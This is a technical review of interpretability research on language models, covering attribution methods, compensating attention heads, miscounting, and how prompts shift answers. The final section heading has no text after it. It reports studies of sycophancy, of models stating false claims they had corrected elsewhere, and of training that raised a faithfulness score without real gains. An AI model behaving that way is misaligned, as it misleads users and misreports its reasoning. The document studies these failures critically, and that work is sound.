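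The rankings could still be right despite these percentages. If 50 relevant tokens each scored 20 times as much as an irrelevant one, 9,950 irrelevant tokens would still account for 91% of the total. But the errors fell disproportionately on punctuation and common words such as "the", which someone reading a map of the scores could mistake for evidence. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which searches for the smallest changes to attention that make the output more likely, did 10 to 30% better.

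### Backup heads and counterweights

Attribution to components has a similar problem. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Three attention heads known as name movers write that name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the original margin of 2.57 between "Mary" and "John" by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

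An ordinary ablation test understates the effect of the name movers because the backups replace them. It also understates the effect of the backups, which do little while the name movers work. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much each head's effect grows once the name movers are removed. This measure scored 0.941 at distinguishing the eight backups from the other heads, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution score computed on the intact model, where 0.5 is chance.

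When the rest of a model compensates for a removed attention head, it usually does so only in part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens and found many heads in later layers whose removal lowered the right word's logit by less than their direct contribution to it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent compensation comes from a later component no longer subtracting from the answer, rather than from a backup switching on. Suppose a head adds 4 logits to the right answer and a later neuron, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts half of what the head adds. Together they contribute 2 logits. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the answer loses 2 logits instead of 4, even though nothing has replaced the head.

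To separate the two explanations, they varied the strength of the signal instead of only deleting it. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise suddenly, while a counterweight should respond along a straight line:

contribution(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A counterweight has a negative γ. On true-or-false questions in four models, 68 of the 81 downstream components they examined had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name-prediction circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. These results support their account in these cases, but they chose the 81 components for links to words about truth and falsehood,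 so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

Under either explanation, direct logit attribution and ablation can give different numbers for the same head without either being wrong. In the example, the head directly adds 4 logits to the answer, but removing it lowers the answer by 2 logits. Ahmad and colleagues add that direct attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, which may be why earlier studies found compensation mainly in late layers.

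### Attribution and the model's own account

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether the prompt words that drove a model's answer also drove its subsequent explanation of that answer. They collected more than 85,000 multiple-choice answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each answer and each explanation, they scored how strongly each word in the question influenced it. They then compared the two word rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

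In one case, the smaller model answered "windy" to a question about sails, and attribution traced this answer to the words "sails" and "windy". The best of its five explanations, that wind fills sails, had a correlation of 0.25 with the answer, and the worst, about calm seas, had a correlation of 0.08.

Average agreement depended heavily on the attribution method. With LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the effects, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.22 across models and question sets. With a version of integrated gradients, it ranged from 0.39 to 0.46. Agreement was about the same for right and wrong answers. Some mismatch is reasonable, since an explanation may discuss the rejected options and so depend on words that mattered little to the choice.

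Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations that agreed better with their answers. Agreement rose, including on question sets outside the training data, but the gains did not carry over from one attribution method to the other. If the training had made the explanations reflect the real causes of the answers, both methods should have shown some improvement. The training may instead have taught the models to score well on one measure.

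Models can also assign importance scores themselves. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied this for deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. In most settings, agreement was lower for individual tokens than for whole fields of a record.

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, inferred which information models treat as important from what they kept in summaries. They had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, and tracked which questions the summaries still answered. Models presumably treat information as more important if they keep it in a short summary. They also asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

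The priorities in the summaries were almost identical from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.98, though even a baseline that selected content at random reached 0.92. Repeated ratings correlated at only 0.45. Ratings and summaries correlated at 0.33 on average, from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The 0.33 partly reflects the unstable ratings, and the standard correction for unreliable measurements would raise it to about 0.5. Trienes and colleagues conclude that introspection doesn't give access to a model's priorities. But the models were asked to rate how important each question was, using a prompt that closely followed the instructions for human experts. They weren't asked to predict what their own summaries would keep.

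## Counting errors: the right count inside, the wrong number in the answer

When asked to count ten copies of the word "apple", Meta's Llama-3.2-1B answers 8, although a probe trained on its hidden states can recover the number of copies almost exactly. Several studies from 2026 conclude that language models count correctly and then lose the count before they answer. Late layers contribute to some of these errors, but it is less certain that the models had a usable count before those layers.

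### Ten apples in five models

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested two Llama-3.2 and three Qwen2.5 models. The main prompt listed "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked for the count as an integer only. Other versions used commas, replaced one "apple" with "banana", or listed ten different words. The space-separated lists were all ten tokens long, so words being split into several tokens cannot explain the errors.

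| Model | Ten apples | Ten apples with commas | Nine apples and a banana | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The wrong answers stay the same over a range of list lengths. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for every length tested from 8 to 15. Llama-3.2-3B settles on 14, but its answers rise above 40 for lists of 35 to 40 apples, so its output still depends partly on length.

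One possible cause is that attention collapses onto a few of the identical tokens. Venkatesh checked this with entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread. Perfectly even attention over ten words would give ln 10, or 2.30. The two models that counted correctly averaged 2.04 and 2.13, and the three that failed averaged 2.05, 2.14 and 2.17, so the overall spread of attention does not explain the errors. An average over layers could still hide a few heads that matter.

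Even attention does not produce a count by itself. In the first layer, the ten apples have identical value vectors, and attention weights add up to one. A head that attends only to apples therefore outputs the same vector for five apples as for ten. The output can depend on the count if the head also attends to other tokens, because more apples take a larger share of the attention. If one other token has the same attention score as each apple, n apples together receive n/(n + 1) of the attention, which is 0.83 for five, 0.91 for ten and 0.92 for eleven. Each extra apple raises the share by less, so neighbouring counts become harder to tell apart. The share would rise in the same way for a list of any other words.

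### From 12 to 8 in layer 14

Venkatesh applied the logit lens at the last position of the ten-apple prompt and recorded which number from 1 to 19 ranked highest. These are the results for the last six of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers.

| Layer | Entering the layer | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
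| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Non-number tokens outrank all the numbers through layer 12, so the 5 and the 3 mean little. In layer 14, the MLP moves 8 to the top of the ranking, where it stays. The right answer, 10, is among the top five tokens from layer 14 onward but never ranks first.

Venkatesh describes the MLP as overwriting a correctly encoded count, but in the readout the number it replaces is 12, which is also wrong. The lens ranked 12 first at the input to layer 14 for lists of 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 apples. Venkatesh infers that the MLP receives the same input whatever the length of the list, but the probe recovers the length from the hidden states at this depth. The states must therefore differ between lists, even though the same number ranks first.

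Llama-3.2-3B fits the overwriting account better. For a list of ten apples, 10 is the top number entering layer 26 of 28, and that layer's MLP replaces it with 14. The top number entering the layer also roughly tracks the list's length. It is 6 for seven apples and 8 for nine, but stays at 10 for eleven and twelve.

### Removing the late MLP

Venkatesh tested whether these MLPs cause the errors by ablating them. In the smaller model, this meant setting layer 14's MLP output to zero. In the larger one, it meant either setting layer 26's MLP output to zero or replacing it with its average on the prompts with ten different words.

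| Apples | 1B, intact | 1B, MLP zeroed | 3B, MLP zeroed | 3B, MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

After layer 14's MLP is ablated, Llama-3.2-1B still answers 8 for a list of ten apples, so the MLP is not necessary for the error attributed to it. Later layers may produce the 8 without it, much as backup heads in GPT-2 Small can replace the name mover heads. The ablation corrects none of the wrong answers. It changes the answer from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15, and it makes the model's correct answer for eight apples wrong.

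The evidence is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B. Both ablations raised the right number's logit relative to the wrong number's at every length, and averaging gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples. Some of this may come from the replacement itself, since the model answers 11 on the prompt with ten different words. But the answers still vary between 8 and 14, which a fixed replacement cannot explain.

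Changing the separators supports the same conclusion. With spaces, layer 26's MLP favoured the wrong answer, 14, over the right one, 10, by 1.75 logits. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it favoured 10 by 2.1 to 4.1 logits, and the model answered 10. But the MLP's contribution does not determine the answer alone. When Venkatesh reworded the question to begin "How many times", the MLP still favoured 14 by 1.06 logits, yet the model answered 10.

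### A probe for count or a probe for length

The claim that the model had the right count rests on the probe. Venkatesh used 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and took the hidden state at the last position after each layer. For each layer, a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, learned to predict the number of apples from 12 of the prompts and was tested on the one left out. The score is

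R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean count)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. Before the first layer, R² was −0.17, which is what a probe with no information would get by always guessing the average of the other 12 counts (1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17). R² exceeded 0.99 after the first layer and was 0.997 at layer 14, a typical error of about 0.2 apples.

Each count appears in only one prompt, so the probe can't have memorised the answer for the held-out prompt. But each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that read the prompt's length and subtracted a constant would do just as well. The score after a single layer makes this a serious possibility, because one round of attention can produce a quantity that rises with length, such as the n/(n + 1) share. The probe also worked on lists of different words, but there the count is the length of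 the list.

To separate a count from a length, the two must vary independently. Venkatesh ran none of three possible controls. The first is to add different numbers of other words to a list with a fixed number of apples. The second is to keep a mixed list fixed and ask about each word in turn, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did for word pairs. The third is to move the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes, which would also show whether the model uses the information.

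The list of nine apples and one banana would have been a simple test of what a probe trained on the apple lists reads. The probe should return 9 if it reads the number of apples and 10 if it reads the length of the list, but Venkatesh reports no probe result for this prompt. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, as a model that counted every item would, although it correctly answered 0 when all the words were "banana".

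Venkatesh instead measured attention in Qwen2.5-3B and found that the banana received two to four times as much as an average apple in 10 of 36 layers. Venkatesh interprets this as the model detecting the banana but failing to correct the count. But an unusual token can attract attention without any later layer subtracting it from a total, so the attention figures don't show that the model had computed 9.

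### Experiments that separate count from length

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, provide the missing control for larger models. They mixed a target item with distractors so the number of targets could vary while the length stayed fixed. They then fitted linear readouts in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The readouts recovered the count and the length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions. These models therefore represent something about the count that is distinct from length.

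The same study shows that a count readable from the hidden state may not be the one the model uses. Changing the hidden state along the count direction at the last position left the answer unchanged in almost every case. Replacing the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt did make the model produce the first token of that prompt's answer. Dai and Fan also shifted the count at every item's position from the middle layers onward. This moved the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift, but had little effect in the other three. In the three models where the answer moved, it seems to depend on a count spread across the list in the middle layers.

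Their results also limit how far the apple experiment generalises. Across 205 models, the median model counted identical items reliably up to 50, and the best up to 627, so failing at ten is typical of weak models. On long lists, the internal count itself seems to become less accurate. Past the point where a model started to fail, a readout fitted on shorter lists no longer gave the exact count at any layer. As the true count rose, the readout's estimate rose more slowly than before in the first layer they tested and fell in the last.

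When larger models miscount short lists, a probe can often still recover the right number from their internal activations. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters lists of 3 to 15 words. On the lists that the models miscounted, a final-layer probe recovered the true number 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This comparison rules out a probe that succeeds by fitting noise, but the probe could still be reading the list's length in tokens, because the lists used common words of one token each.

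In a further control, Ait Hou and colleagues found no single scale of number in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its estimates levelled off at about 10 and were never right. When they left out only one length between 11 and 14, so that the probe had trained on lengths either side of it, the probe recovered that length more than 70% of the time.

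Token length alone does not seem to determine the models' answers. All seven models counted the items in lists of random strings more accurately than in lists of common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. Qwen2.5-32B counted 10 common words correctly every time, but it counted 11 correctly only 5% of the time and usually answered 12. Making it number the items before answering almost eliminated such errors.

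Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether changing a late MLP would correct the answers. They multiplied one MLP's output by −0.5, which halves its size and reverses its direction. They chose the layer using half of the errors and tested it on the other half. This fixed 20% of the errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar errors. On the full set of prompts, the change corrected 84 of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong answers but made 182 of its right answers wrong. The MLP thus contributes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so its main effect is unlikely to be erasing correct counts.

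### A count that the output matrix does not read

A decodable count can also fail to reach the output without being overwritten in late layers. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests video models on counting repeated actions, found that the count could be decoded from the final-layer state that the unembedding matrix converts to logits, but the answers clustered on a preferred number. When answers were restricted to number words, that number was "fifteen" for one model and "eighteen" for another. No layer comes after this state, so the unembedding matrix must give the count too little weight.

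For a simple case, suppose the state contains the count n along one direction. If the row for digit k has a component of size k along it, and the rest of the state contributes −k²/2, then

score(k) = k · n − k²/2

The score for digit k is highest when k equals n. With n = 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4. If the rows had almost no component along the count direction, the scores would barely change with n, however accurately a probe could read n.

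Garcia (2026) proposes this explanation in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*. In models from three families, the cosine between the count directions and the digit rows was at most 0.032 in absolute value, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 perpendicular ones. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Qwen3-8B, typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the digit rows are about as unrelated to the count directions as random vectors would be.

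Retraining only the nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy at counting animals in a passage from 13.7% to 60.7% when Garcia considered only digits as possible answers, but accuracy was 0% in ordinary text generation. Training a small set of extra weights in the attention modules instead gave 83.1% accuracy in generation, on a mixture of counting and addition tasks. So misaligned rows are at most part of the problem.

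Changing attention may have helped more because of where the probes were placed. Garcia's main probes read the average state at the animals' names, while the model produces its answer from the last position. A count can be almost perfectly decodable at the names without reaching the last position in a usable form. The attention training may also have taught the model a better way to count. If so, the improvement would not show that the original model had the answer.

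### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". On 10,000 prompts, split equally among correct answers of 1, 2 and 3, most models were right about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly.

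Linear probes did much better. In Qwen2.5-3B, they recovered how often a letter occurs in a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers. For the whole word, accuracy was above 80% at the word's last token but below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Some of the information is therefore already missing at the end of the prompt before any late layer could suppress it.

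Datta and colleagues used different words in the training and test data, so they didn't train probes on random labels. Keeping the words separate prevents the probe from memorising them, but the probe could still use word length as a cue, since a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one.

To look for suppression, the researchers took about 100 wrong answers per model and used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the right one. The table shows how many percentage points each late component added to this gap on average.

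| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention in the final layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the final layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The final MLP accounts for nearly all of the late effect in Llama, but in Qwen the final attention module contributes slightly more. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the right answer. The gap between the wrong and right answers could also widen because the last layers make the model more confident in whichever answer already leads. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45, tripling the difference between their logits widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.29 without changing their order. Because the sample contained only wrong answers, a general increase in confidence would look like suppression. Measuring the same gap when the model answers correctly would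 help distinguish the two explanations.

Activation patching gave some independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one final-layer head's output from a prompt with the desired answer into a prompt with a different answer made the desired answer less likely. But the study did not remove the final MLP to see whether the right count returned, so it cannot show how many errors that MLP causes.

### Wrong answers that appear early

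Some wrong answers take over before the late layers. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni, which accepts audio, the same multiple-choice questions with either an audio clip or the model's own written caption of it. For one clip of a roar, the model answered "lion" from the audio and "wolf" from the caption. They found 73 clips that the model got right from the audio but wrong from the caption, and used the logit lens to find where the wrong concept first took over.

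The wrong concept took over at a median of 12% of the way through the layers. It did so in roughly the first third of the model in 46 of the 73 cases, and before the output layer in about 85%. Fan and colleagues report that the model typically never corrected the error. The captions had left out the sound that decided the answer, so later layers could not recover it. In a counting task, such as counting a list of ten apples, the input contains all the information needed.

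The exact depth is uncertain because the logit lens is least reliable in early layers, where Fan and colleagues call its readouts noisy. They also knew the final wrong answer when they searched for its first appearance, so they could more easily mistake a chance early match for a decision. They did not patch hidden states on these 73 errors to check whether the early concept caused the answer.

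## Answers changed by wrong examples, user opinions and routine requests

Some errors are caused by the prompt, unlike miscounting a list of apples. The prompt may contain worked examples with wrong labels, a user's wrong opinion, or a request based on a false claim. Researchers have argued that in all three cases the model computes the right answer internally but then outputs a different one. The evidence is best for wrong examples, where middle-layer readouts are more accurate than the output.

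### Worked examples with the wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 worked examples and then a new item to classify. The items came from 14 datasets on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt had one version with correct labels and another with consistently wrong ones, so that every positive review might be labelled "negative". The researchers then used the logit lens to see which label scored highest at each layer.

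For tasks with two labels, a readout counted as right if the true label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset. If a layer's median probability for "positive" is 0.7, a positive review counts as right only if the layer gives "positive" a probability above 0.7. This corrects for a layer's bias toward one label, but it also means that a layer can score well even when an unrelated word ranks highest.

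In the early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples. From what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer onward, it rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. The critical layer was nearly the same for all datasets, at layer 13 or 14 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama-2-7B. When the examples were wrong, all 11 models were more accurate if stopped early than if run in full. The table gives average accuracy for three of them, with and without the late layers.

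| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, no late layers | Wrong labels, no late attention | Right labels, full model | Right labels, no late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a large gain. The shortened GPT-J was still 16 points less accurate with wrong examples than with right ones, compared with 28 points for the full model, so more than half of the accuracy loss was already present at the layer where the experimenters stopped.

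Whether the final answer is an error is also debatable, because the examples follow a consistent rule, and a user who had deliberately reversed the labels would want the model to follow it. To test whether the models treat the labels as arbitrary symbols, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" for film reviews. Given wrong examples, the middle layers did better than chance with the original labels but not with the letters. The middle layers therefore seem to use the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the late layers seem to use the rule in the prompt.

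Attention heads that copy labels explain part of the change. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item, and scored each head as

score = Σ attention to labels of same-class examples − (1 / (number of labels − 1)) · Σ attention to other labels

Setting the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads to zero narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets, with little loss when the examples were right. Removing random heads barely helped. The five heads were selected using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, where they raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's. Attention and output agree here, since the heads attend to the wrong label and the model outputs it, but the middle-layer readout disagrees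 with both.

### A user's wrong opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, measured it by adding a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to MMLU exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models of similar size chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions a model would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often the user's opinion changed a right answer to a wrong one.

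Claiming to be a beginner or an expert changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. Attributing the opinion to someone else had a larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with a self-described beginner 48.7% of the time, but with a beginner described as "they" only 23.9% of the time.

To find where the preference changes, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and gave each option x a score between 0 and 1:

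score(x) = (logit(x) − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

Here "lowest" and "highest" refer to the four answer letters. In Llama, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained an opinion. In Qwen, the change came at about layer 22.

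When the prompt included a user's opinion, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer in Llama. Despite the paper's title, the opinion seems to prevent the right answer from forming more than it overrides it, and Wang and colleagues make a similar point when they discuss the readouts. Stopping at a middle layer would have recovered little of the lost accuracy, unlike in GPT-J with wrong examples.

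They also describe a second stage, because the KL divergence between the readouts with and without the opinion did not rise sharply until a few layers after the preference had shifted. But the shift in preference could produce both results by itself. Suppose the letters A and B have a combined probability of 0.01 at a middle layer, split 9 to 1, and the opinion reverses the split. The divergence is only about 0.02 nats, because other words have the remaining 0.99. If A and B have a combined probability of 1 at the final layer, the same reversal gives 1.76 nats.

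As a causal test, Wang and colleagues copied hidden states between prompts with and without the opinion. Copying from the neutral prompt lowered Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying the other way raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, Llama's last. Only the output formula follows that layer, so a patch at the answer position carries over the other prompt's answer. The 47% is close to Llama's agreement rate when the prompt includes the opinion. A patch around layer 16 would have tested their account better.

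### Whether the model registers the user's mistake

A model could notice that the user is wrong without ranking the right answer first. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the attention heads that respond to a user's wrong answer with those that respond to a false statement on its own. In 12 open models, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same. Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements rose only from 69% to 70%.

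This is good evidence that Gemma uses information about the error to resist the user. The result doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3-8B agreed with all the wrong opinions, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy on the statements stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

An attention map would not have shown the difference in Gemma, because the top heads attended to the same places, such as punctuation and the word "correct", whether the user was right or wrong. The information about the mistake was in the value vectors.

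Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a late reversal. At each layer, Pandey subtracted the average log-odds in trials where the model agreed with the user from the average in trials where it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B this difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and ended at 8.9. In Mistral-7B it fell from 6.6 to 3.5, and in Llama-3.1-70B it was highest at the final layer. Pandey interprets the falls in the two smaller models as later layers overriding a right answer.

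The difference in log-odds between disagreeing and agreeing trials can shrink without the model reversing its preference in any trial. For example, the log-odds in favour of disagreeing might be +12 at a middle layer in trials where the model finally disagrees, and −8 in trials where it agrees. If they end at +5 and −4, the difference falls from 20 to 9, although each trial favoured its final response throughout. Evidence of overriding would have to come from the agreeing trials, where the log-odds would start positive and turn negative.

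Agreement on matters of taste may work differently from agreement on facts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found fairly unified representations of the two in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

### A false claim inside a routine request

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 requests that each contain a false claim. One asks for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008. Given only this request, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. They then added that the user was writing a literature review, asked for LaTeX format, and told the model to limit itself to what had been outlined. With these additions, DeepSeek described the features of a 2008 debut.

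| Model | Claims corrected on their own | Share of these accepted in at least one context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

The last column uses a generous counting rule. Chen and colleagues tried each claim in up to ten contexts and counted it as accepted if the model accepted it in at least one. A model that accepted claims 20% of the time, independently in each context, would reach 89% over ten contexts. In a separate test that combined all the parts of the context, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%.

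The instruction about scope had a larger effect than any other single part of the prompt. Across six models, adding only the user's background raised full acceptance by an average of 0.4 percentage points, while adding a mild instruction such as "no disclaimers needed" raised it by 10.1. GPT-5.1 accepted 18.3% of claims with a mild instruction, 61.0% when the prompt also discouraged verification, and 90.0% when told to state the claim as fact without caveats. Much of the behaviour is therefore the model following the user's request not to comment. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that suppression happens when the model selects its response, but it makes the result less surprising.

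To study the mechanism, Chen and colleagues took 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a longer prompt. At the last position of the prompt, the hidden states for the two versions overlapped in layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23, and moved slightly closer after that. They conclude that the model commits to accepting the claim in the middle layers. But the longer prompt also includes instructions on format and length, which the hidden state at the last position has to encode, and this could also explain the gap. Comparing longer prompts in which the model accepted the claim with longer prompts in which it still corrected it would separate the two explanations.

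### What a cosine above 0.99 can show

The hidden states at the false claim's tokens hardly differed between the two versions, with cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. Perplexity and entropy, which measure how unexpected the claim's words were to the model, correlated at 0.96 and 0.90 between the versions. Chen and colleagues infer that the model encoded the claim identically and detected the error in both.

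The architecture nearly guarantees this result. In the paper's example prompts, the instruction about scope comes after the claim. A position in these models can't attend to later ones, so text after the claim can't affect the states at the claim's tokens. Only text before the claim, such as the user's background, can change them, and the background had almost no effect on acceptance. With nothing added before the claim, the cosine would be exactly 1, even in a model that didn't encode that the claim was false. The same applies to the two measures of surprise.

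Those measures can also confuse falsehood with obscurity, since a true but obscure statement can contain unexpected words. Comparing each false claim with its corrected version would show whether the model responds to the falsehood. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the claims are equally surprising with and without the context, because the correlation would still be perfect if the context halved the perplexity of every claim.

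Two states can also have a cosine of 0.99 and lead to different answers. Suppose the toy model's states have a third coordinate that is always 100 and that the unembedding matrix multiplies by zero. The states (4, 1, 100) and (1, 4, 100) have a cosine of 0.999, yet the first gives Paris a probability of 0.79 and the second gives France 0.79. Real hidden states often have such oversized coordinates.

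Averaging can also hide a difference. Chen and colleagues averaged the states over all the tokens of a claim before comparing them. If 19 of a claim's 20 tokens had states pointing in one shared direction in both prompts, and the state at "2008" was perpendicular both to that direction and to its counterpart in the other prompt, the averages would still have a cosine similarity of 0.997.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured how well the cosine distance between internal states (1 minus their cosine similarity) tracks predictions in three models. They compared the state at a word such as "bank" in a sentence about a river with the state at the same word in a sentence about money. The distance between the two states rose and then fell with layer depth.

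| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The next-token predictions decoded from these states kept diverging. In GPT-2, their KL divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. The cosine similarity between states can therefore increase even as their predictions diverge. Some of the rise in KL divergence was due to data selection, because Scott and colleagues kept only sentence pairs that led to different final predictions.

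The late states are still far from parallel, with a cosine of 0.83 (a distance of 0.17) in one model and below 0.6 in the other two. The study shows that the angle between states is a poor guide to how much predictions differ. It does not show that real states with a cosine above 0.99 produce different outputs. Scott and colleagues also swapped states between the two sentences. Swaps in late layers carried over about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens, as expected so close to the output. Swaps in middle layers are more informative, and carried over 66 to 79% for words with unrelated meanings.

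### Attention to the false claim

Chen and colleagues also compared attention from the last position to the claim when the claim appeared in context and on its own. In layers 3 to 11, the claim received about 0.6 times as much attention in context as on its own, and in layers 19 to 27 it received 2 to 2.3 times as much. They conclude that the context draws attention away from the claim while the model is forming its response, and that attention returns too late to change the response.

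These figures are not shares of attention. The study divides the attention per claim token by the amount each token would receive if attention were even:

relative attention = (attention on the claim / tokens in the claim) × tokens in the prompt

A longer prompt raises this number even when the claim's share of attention stays the same. Suppose the claim has 20 tokens and receives 30% of the attention both in a 30-token prompt without the context and in a 60-token prompt with it. Relative attention is 0.45 in the short prompt and 0.9 in the long one, a ratio of 2. With the same lengths, the early ratio of 0.6 would mean that the claim's share had dropped to 0.3 times its original level.

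The early decrease in attention is therefore probably real, and may be larger than it looks. The late increase may come entirely from the longer prompt. However, any added text tends to cause a decrease, because it takes up some of the attention. To show that the early decrease causes the model to accept the claim, researchers would have to restore the early attention and see whether the model corrects the claim again.

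### Restoring the right answer in newer models

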